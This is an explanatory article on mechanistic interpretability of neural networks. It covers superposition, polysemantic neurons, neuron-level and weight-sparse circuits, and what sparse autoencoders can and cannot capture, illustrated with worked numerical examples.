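# Mechanistic interpretability beyond neurons: the geometry of representations, attention and gradients, and why circuits form

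## What a network's parts are and what it means to explain them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and algorithms that produce it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and a procedure that fits the weights to example data, but nobody chooses the resulting weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), compares explaining a network to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

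Interpretability researchers used to focus mostly on why a model made one particular decision, for instance which pixels led a classifier to label a photograph "dog". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from mechanistic work, which aims to explain how the model solves a whole class of problems. That requires some view of what the model's parts are. Many researchers now argue that individual neurons, the most obvious candidates among the parts engineers build in, are the wrong parts, and that an explanation needs other mathematical objects: directions and curved surfaces in the space of internal states, statistical relations in the training data, the functions by which a network compares pairs of words, and the geometry of the training process. Even a correct account of how a finished network computes may not explain why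 training produced that computation.

### From text to prediction

Most of the research concerns the transformer, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer of this kind takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each position in the text then has its own running list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream.

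The model then applies a series of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head multiplies that position's query with the key of each position up to and including it, which gives each a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head takes information from is separable from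 what information it takes and how it writes that to the residual stream.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinearity, in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The block multiplies each activation by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds the products to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary item, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

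Since every block adds its output to what is already there, the stream at any depth is a plain sum:

residual stream = token embedding + all attention outputs so far + all feed-forward outputs so far

A head in layer 3 can therefore affect a neuron in layer 20 without going through the layers in between. Real transformers also rescale the vector before each block uses it (layer normalisation), but Elhage and colleagues leave this step out, arguing that most of it can be merged into neighbouring weights. Their picture is still the standard one, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses it to map connections between all heads and neurons in whole models. Although the blocks' outputs are summed, the blocks are not independent, because what a feed-forward block adds depends nonlinearly on everything that earlier blocks have added.

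The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Components therefore have to share dimensions, which is one reason to doubt that each dimension has its own meaning.

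### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The gradient is a list containing, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step computes the gradient on some examples and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

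Two weights are enough to show the arithmetic. Let a model predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the loss be the squared difference between prediction and target. The only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 3, and the weights start at (0.5, 0.5). The prediction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, the error is −1.5, and the loss is 2.25. The gradient is twice the error times the input, which gives (−3, −6). With a step size (learning rate) of 0.05, the new weights are

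(0.5, 0.5) − 0.05 × (−3, −6) = (0.65, 0.8)

and the new prediction is 2.25, with a loss of about 0.56. Further steps halve the error each time, and the weights settle at (0.8, 1.1).

Any pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 has zero loss, including (1, 1) and (3, 0). Training arrives at (0.8, 1.1) because every gradient here is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights can move only along the line through their starting point parallel to (1, 2). Starting at (0, 0) would have led to (0.6, 1.2). Large networks have billions of weights and far more data, and they too can usually fit their data in many ways.

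### Activations as points in a space

The numbers that a layer produces for one token form an activation vector, and a vector of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. The coordinate axes of that space are its standard basis, and in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block each axis is one neuron. A direction is any weighted combination of axes. If a direction has length one, the amount of a vector that lies along it is the dot product of the two. For example, the activation vector (3, 1) has a value of 3 along the first axis and 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A neuron is therefore a special case of a direction, and whether it matters more than other directions depends on what the network does with the vector next.

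ReLU makes the neuron axes matter. Applied to (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). But if we first rotate the space by 45 degrees, the point moves to about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Because the result depends on the choice of axes, researchers say that the layer has a privileged basis. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning, because blocks read from it and write to it through matrices. Rotating the whole stream, and all those matrices to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

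In practice, the axes of the residual stream do have some special significance, although the architecture gives no reason to expect it. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* rules out layer normalisation and the finite precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and provisionally traces the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. An argument from architecture alone can therefore be wrong about which axes matter, because the training algorithm can also favour some of them.

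### What practitioners assume

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, traces the practice of looking inside networks back to the 1986 paper that popularised the standard way of computing gradients. That paper examined every weight and activation of a small network. The present programme began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposed studying the insides of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as a biologist studies cells. It made three claims, which it called speculative: networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in a layer (and often simply to single neurons); weights connect features into circuits; and analogous features and circuits form in different models. It acknowledged having only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

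Olah and colleagues described a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars by combining features from earlier layers, with windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The features are "wheel", "window" and "car", the circuit is the set of weights between them, and a person can state the algorithm in a sentence. Their best-supported case was a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. The team checked which images excited these neurons and read a curve-detecting algorithm off the weights. They then set all the weights of a fresh copy by hand to follow that algorithm, and the copy largely mimicked the original. This is much stronger evidence than a gallery of curved images, since a wrong reading of the weights would probably have produced a bad detector. Olah and colleagues also proposed a general standard, that anyone who understands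 a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights are edited.

Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2021, starting with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. They acknowledged that they had made little progress in understanding those blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Work on circuits in larger language models followed in 2022 and 2023.

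Mechanistic interpretability assumes that activations encode features, that layers combine features into circuits, and that circuits implement algorithms people can understand. Barez and colleagues write that the field's core hypotheses about representation and computation are "not yet rigorously proven", and they allow that a network may use concepts for which humans have no words. The assumption that people can understand the algorithms is perhaps the least secure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that when networks generalise beyond their training data, humans can understand the algorithms they have learned. They present it as a conjecture and argue that the field cannot succeed unless it is true. Each circuit that someone explains is evidence for it, though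 researchers naturally publish the circuits they managed to explain.

### Testing an explanation by intervention

Finding that some internal quantity goes along with a behaviour is not enough. Researchers can often train a simple classifier, or probe, to read a property such as the grammatical number of a noun from a layer's activations, but the network itself may make no use of that information. The standard remedy is to change the internal value by hand, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the outputs. Mueller and colleagues write the size of the change as an indirect effect:

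indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the internal value under test, and m is a measure of the output. In the first term z takes its natural value z₁, and in the second the experimenter sets it to z₂.

If z₂ is zero or an average over many inputs, the intervention is an ablation, which removes whatever z contributed on this input. If z₂ comes from a run on a different input, the intervention is activation patching. As an invented example, take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and let m be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose m is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. The experimenter reruns the first prompt with one attention head's output replaced by its output from the second, and m drops to 1. The indirect effect is 3, out of a total difference of 8, so this head's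 output carries some of the information that separates the two answers.

The choice of z₂ affects what one can conclude. Zero may be a value the component never takes in normal use, in which case a drop in performance could reflect general disruption. A patch from a matched prompt keeps most things equal and isolates the effect of the landmark. Small effects are also hard to interpret because networks often contain redundant pathways, and a component that matters may appear unimportant if another one compensates for it.

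The same method is also used to test circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a circuit in a language model as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for a given behaviour. Its nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and its edges are the flows of information between them through the residual stream. A circuit is necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the experimenter replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from another input. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

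### Units, mechanisms and origins

It helps to keep three questions apart: which units to describe, how those units compute, and why training produced them.

The causal test alone is not enough to identify a network's units. Researchers can intervene on a whole layer, a head, a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction that cuts across all of them, and several of these interventions may affect the same behaviour. In the example above, intervening on the head's whole output had an effect, but perhaps only one direction within that output encoded the city. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, and what should replace these units is an open problem.

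Circuits address how the units compute. The two-weight model multiplies its inputs by 0.8 and 1.1 and adds the results, so the input (1, 2) gives 3. This describes the computation completely, and one can use it to predict exactly what ablating either weight would do. But ablation can't show why the weights are (0.8, 1.1) when (1, 1) would also give 3. That depends on the starting point, the training example and the update rule, and testing it requires changing one of them and training again.

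Researchers do not always mark this difference, partly because the word "why" covers both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "why does the network generalise in this specific way?" among the questions of interpretability, and the answers they have in mind describe internal mechanisms. Barez and colleagues note that methods for tracing a behaviour to particular training examples are not generally considered mechanistic, because they link the behaviour to the data without explaining the computation in between. They add that researchers increasingly combine the two approaches, using a model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from and the training data to check it.

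## Single neurons as units of explanation

Neurons are a better choice for a network's units than any other set of directions one could pick without looking at the data, because they form the privileged basis of a feed-forward block's hidden layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow Elhage and colleagues in holding that such a basis encourages features to line up with its axes. The network can still learn features that don't line up with them.

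Neurons are also easy to study. Mueller and colleagues point out that a researcher can intervene on every neuron in a model, one at a time, without training anything extra. A layer of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, which is a finite number but far too many to test. There are infinitely many directions that don't line up with neurons, so finding the useful ones requires a classifier, an autoencoder or some other added module.

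Early evidence from image classifiers suggested that features line up with neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted the distinct visual concepts that individual units detected in one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The experimenters then rotated the layer's activation space at random and counted again. A rotation loses no information, so the count should have stayed about the same if typical directions were as readable as neurons. It fell by 80 per cent, and partial rotations produced smaller falls. Neurons in that layer are therefore much more readable than random directions, though some carefully chosen set of directions might be better still.

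### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that have no evident connection. Neurons with a single meaning are monosemantic. Olah and colleagues found a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also found that one layer of the network combines wheels and windows to detect cars, but the next layer has no pure car detector and spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Someone tracing the car circuit neuron by neuron would lose track of the car feature at that layer.

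The usual way to name a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that activate the neuron more weakly are often very different from the top examples and can't be reliably predicted from them.

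*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), reported that a neuron in BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, could look like a clean detector of one concept in one dataset and of a different concept in another. This is a good reason to distrust neuron names, but the problem lies partly in the method of naming a neuron from the examples that activate it most in a single dataset. A direction that cuts across neurons could be misnamed in the same way.

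### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Two neurons are enough to illustrate it.

Suppose a layer of two neurons has to pass on three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Two features could have an axis each, but there is no third axis. So give the three features directions 120 degrees apart:

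f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

| Features on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
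| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two directions each pick up −0.5, which the ReLU removes, so the recovery is exact. When two are active, the network recovers the right pair, but each at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and none of the features is recovered.

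Whether this scheme works better than giving each feature its own axis depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is on independently with probability *p*. A scheme that gives features 1 and 2 an axis each and always outputs zero for feature 3 has an expected squared error of *p*. Sharing has an expected squared error of 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³, because it makes errors only when features coincide. If each feature is on 1 per cent of the time, the errors are 0.01 without sharing and about 0.00015 with it. Sharing is better until *p* reaches about 46 per cent. Most things a language model might need to represent, such as a particular city or programming error, are absent from nearly all text, so training a network to represent many of them strongly favours letting them overlap.

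The neurons in the example do not match the features. Neuron 1 equals x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. An observer would probably name it after feature 1, which activates it most strongly, but the readouts of features 2 and 3 also depend on its negative values. Oikarinen and Weng warn about this kind of error. Neuron 2 equals 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃, so it rises with feature 2, falls with feature 3, and is zero both when feature 1 is on alone and when features 2 and 3 are on together.

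If we now rotate all three directions by 30 degrees, every dot product stays the same, so the network's output does too. But neuron 2 now has a value of 0.5 for features 1 and 2 and −1 for feature 3. It has become polysemantic in the ordinary sense, responding equally to two unrelated features, even though the computation hasn't changed.

The rotation does no harm because these two neurons have no nonlinearity of their own. If each had a ReLU, the original layout would give (1, 0) for feature 1, (0, 0.87) for feature 2 and (0, 0) for feature 3. Each neuron would then respond to exactly one feature, and the third feature would be lost. A real feed-forward layer has both a privileged basis, which favours neurons that respond to a single feature, and a shortage of neurons, which favours several features sharing a neuron. Specialised neurons also seem to reduce accuracy in practice. Facebook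 AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* reports that discouraging neurons from specialising in single image classes raised one classifier's test accuracy by over 2 per cent.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to count and compare with its number of neurons.

### Neurons against principal components

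If neurons are a poor basis, some other basis should do measurably better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the simplest alternatives, principal components. The first principal component of a set of activation vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. If two neurons always have equal activations, a single component along (0.71, 0.71) captures all of the variation, while each neuron alone captures half.

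The experiment used AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each layer, the researchers collected activations from before the nonlinearity and computed their principal components. They then visualised each component and each neuron as a row of image patches, sampled at successive points along that direction from the lowest activation to the highest. If the direction tracks something a person can recognise, the patches should change in an orderly way from left to right.

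In a user study, Dey and colleagues showed 22 participants two versions of each visualisation, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked them to pick the one with a coherent transition. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The gap was widest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

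They also compared how many principal components and how many neurons it takes to account for most of a layer's variance. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 principal components account for 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, while it takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to account for the same share. They then measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet as they removed directions one after another. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

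The variance result is less impressive than it looks, because principal components capture the most variance that any given number of directions can, so neurons could at best have matched them. The size of the gap still shows that the layer's neurons vary together in a small number of patterns. The user study and the ablation carry more weight because their results could have gone the other way. But the user study tested whether people could see an orderly progression, which is easier than describing the progression or predicting how the network will respond to a new image.

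This study and *Network Dissection* both used AlexNet but tested different directions, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. *Network Dissection* rotated the neuron basis at random and found that this destroyed readable units, while this study chose directions from the activations and found them more readable than neurons. The measures also differed, since *Network Dissection* counted matches with a list of visual concepts. Together, the results suggest that AlexNet's neurons are more readable than random directions but less readable than directions fitted to the data. Principal components are unlikely to be the best such directions, because they must be at right angles to each other and so could not recover the three overlapping directions in the example above.

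### The same algorithm in different neurons

An explanation in terms of neurons may also fail to carry over to another model. Part of the reason is trivial, since reordering the neurons in a feed-forward layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. Neuron 500 in one model therefore has no particular relation to neuron 500 in a model trained from a different random starting point. For the explanation to carry over, the second model must have some neuron with the same role, in any position.

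Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most circuit studies examine a single model, and frequently a single checkpoint (a saved copy from one moment in training), so readers cannot tell whether the circuit is a general phenomenon or an accident of that run. They note that even high-level findings can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's initial weights and other random choices. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) is one of the few studies to address this problem. It followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the algorithms stayed much the same even though the components that carried them out changed.

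That finding supports circuits but counts against describing them in terms of neurons. If the components change while the algorithm stays the same, a claim about a whole family of models has to describe the algorithm. The finding does not count against using neurons to trace a behaviour in one finished model, where the neurons are fixed. Biderman and colleagues point out a similar variation in sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, which can learn different features when they start from different random values.

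### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues dispute the common assumption among researchers who trace circuits that a circuit made of neurons would be too large to be useful. Because of this assumption, researchers have mostly built circuits from autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neuron baseline. Those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, after a matrix has mixed the neurons' activations together. The activations just before that matrix have a privileged basis, but the output does not.

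Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", and harder versions have another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The metric *m* is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate every neuron's influence on the metric, kept the *k* most influential neurons as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

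The test for sufficiency sets every neuron outside the circuit to its average:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

A second score, completeness, replaces the circuit in the numerator with the rest of the network, so it measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose *m* is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with every neuron ablated, 3.8 for the circuit alone, and 0.6 for the rest of the network without the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.94, and completeness is (0.6 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.03.

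Moving from block outputs to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller but did not quite close the gap with autoencoder features. A better way of estimating influence, called RelP, closed the rest. RelP freezes the model's nonlinear operations at the values they take on a given input, computes the gradient of the metric with respect to each neuron, and multiplies it by the change in that neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair. The final test runs on the original model, with nothing frozen. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to the number of features the autoencoder circuits needed.

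This is strong evidence against the assumption that neuron circuits must be huge. Using neurons also avoids a weakness of autoencoders, which reconstruct activations imperfectly and leave an error term that nobody can interpret. But subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and the 200 neurons do not produce it alone, since the attention heads are excluded from the comparison and keep running as normal. The connections between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, the researchers needed around 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

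A second experiment tested whether neuron circuits are readable. The instruction-tuned version of the same model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

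The steering shows that these neurons have the effects their groups suggest, but not that the 23 neurons fully explain the answer, since the researchers chose them by hand for being understandable and left out more than nine tenths of what the tracing had found. A test on one neuron from the "say a capital" group gives cleaner evidence. For most of 50 questions about different capitals, changing only that neuron's activation, to between zero and twice its normal value, could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

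### Training a network to have readable neurons

OpenAI researchers changed the network instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it hard for the network to spread a concept over many coordinates. The constraint also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating it would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

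To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

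In one task the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. The first feed-forward block computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first value as its key and the second as its value vector. At the end of the string the head therefore attends to the opening mark, copies its type forward, and the model outputs the matching mark.

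Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. This average gets weaker as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the diagrams, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake that no one had built into the tests.

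Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some units in the sparse models are still polysemantic, especially in the circuits for harder tasks.

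A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that this is not true of the dense models used for comparison.

This work suggests that neurons in ordinary models are hard to read because of how people train networks, and that a network can do at least simple tasks with readable neurons. It doesn't make the neurons of ordinary models any easier to read. Gao and colleagues also tried to apply the explanations to a dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps between the two models' activations. Changing the sparse model's "quote type" value and mapping that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output the other quotation mark. A second edit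 of this kind had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

### Names for concepts and parts of a cause

The argument over neurons mixes two claims. The first is that neurons are poor labels for concepts, because a neuron's activity rarely corresponds to a single statement about the input. The second, which doesn't follow from the first, is that neurons are poor units for tracing causes, because one can't find a small set of them that produces a behaviour.

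In the example with three features, turning on feature 2 gives the activation vector (−0.5, 0.87). Setting neuron 2 to zero changes the vector to (−0.5, 0), and the readouts after the ReLU are 0, 0.25 and 0.25. Feature 2 drops to a quarter of its strength, so neuron 2 is one of its causes. But the same intervention also produces feature 3 at quarter strength, even though feature 3 was never in the input, so changing neuron 2 is an imprecise way to manipulate feature 2.

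The findings on top activations and changing datasets, together with the AlexNet user study, are good evidence against naming single neurons in ordinary models. The evidence about their causal role is divided. Removing principal components did more harm than removing neurons in most layers of AlexNet, while neurons matched autoencoder features in Llama. These results can both be right. Dey and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they vary over all images, whereas Arora and colleagues ranked them by their estimated influence on one behaviour, which a neuron with modest variance may still control. The networks also differ, and Arora and colleagues suggest that newer transformer designs may favour sparse activations, in which case a result from a 2012 image classifier may not apply to them.

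The Dallas circuit contains both kinds of case. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the automatic description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston. No one would guess either neuron's role in answering this question from its description. The circuit became readable when the researchers sorted the neurons into groups with names like "Texas". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for principled ways of clustering them.

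## Directions, sparse dictionaries and weight components

Finding meaningful groups of neurons by hand does not scale, so most researchers have looked for better units among the directions in activation space. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a feature as a direction, and the feature's intensity as how far the activation vector extends in that direction. An activation vector is then a weighted sum of the directions of the features present, as in the example with three features in two neurons.

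The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some features as directions, and the strong form is that they represent every feature this way. The evidence for the weak form is good, since researchers have found many directions that track a recognisable property and change the output when intervened on. But these examples can't establish the strong form, especially when they were found with methods that search only for directions.

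### Reasons to doubt the strong form

Suppose a model recognises coloured shapes and represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A dictionary with nine directions could give each combination its own, such as "red circle" or "blue square". This would fit the data just as well, but it would hide that the model handles colour and shape separately. A large enough dictionary could assign a direction to every example in the dataset. Finding more directions with a bigger dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has more features.

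A direction may also represent something that a person could not recognise from the input. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program. A network could store a similar variable along a single direction, consistent with the strong form, but nobody could name it from the texts that activate it. Researchers who grade directions by whether the activating texts have something in common assume that each direction is understandable in isolation, which goes beyond the linear hypothesis.

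The most basic objection is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store explicitly anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations turned out well. The program stores its final choice, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. A complete list of a system's features could therefore omit the reason for its behaviour. AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, however, so this example doesn't show that the layers of a language model do anything similar. Some researchers have hoped to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. That plan requires the strong form to be true, while looking for particular dangerous features requires only the weak one.

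### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a longer list of non-negative activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from a dictionary of directions d₁, …, dₘ:

z = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here W is a matrix, and b and c are vectors. Training adjusts all of these and the directions to minimise

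loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that without this term the encoder could produce sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation. The second term penalizes the total activation, which pushes most of the z values to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to reconstruction accuracy. The directions have a fixed length of one because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Some newer designs, such as TopK, replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest activations.

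The objective rewards short descriptions of the activations, regardless of what the network does with x. The hope is that the network's own features give the shortest descriptions, but this can fail even when the strong form is true. In the two-neuron example, suppose that features 1 and 2 always occur together. The data then contain only their sum, (0.5, 0.87), which also has length one. An SAE can describe this sum with one direction at a penalty of λ, or with the two true directions at a penalty of 2λ, so the single direction has the lower penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that no objective of this kind can reliably separate features that always co-occur, unless it makes further assumptions.

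### A dictionary on a circle

A different problem arises when a concept varies continuously. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius one, and an SAE has *n* directions spaced evenly around the circle, with one active at a time. The error is largest for a point halfway between two directions, at an angle of π/n from each. The best reconstruction activates one of them at strength cos(π/n), leaving an error of sin(π/n). With 12 directions the worst error is about 0.26, and it takes 32 to get it below 0.1. Two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, describe every point exactly, where θ is the point's angle on the circle.

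An SAE could use those coordinates too. Its activations can't be negative, so it would need four directions, one for each end of each axis, with up to two active at once. But the sparsity penalty raises the loss when two are active. With λ = 0.1, a point midway between two axes has activations of 0.71 and 0.71, which give a loss of 0.14. With 32 directions, even the worst-placed point has a loss of only 0.11, of which 0.10 is the penalty and 0.01 the squared error. The objective doesn't depend on the dictionary's size, so 32 narrow directions have a lower loss than four broad ones. Someone inspecting the 32 directions one by one would find detectors for times such as "about three in the afternoon", and might never notice that together they form a circle.

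Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how SAEs treat such curves and surfaces, or manifolds, in practice. The team came from several universities and Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research. They distinguish three outcomes:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of directions spans the flat space that contains the manifold, as two coordinates do for a circle.
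- Shattering: each direction responds to its own stretch of the manifold, with little overlap.
- Dilution: many partly redundant directions overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole.

Good reconstruction is compatible with all three. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised encoder achieves capture if the dictionary contains *k* directions spanning the manifold's *k*-dimensional space, the reconstruction is good, and the dot product of any two dictionary directions has an absolute value below 1/(2*k* − 1). For a circle, *k* is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Neighbouring directions in the 32-direction dictionary have a dot product of 0.98, so the proof does not cover such dictionaries.

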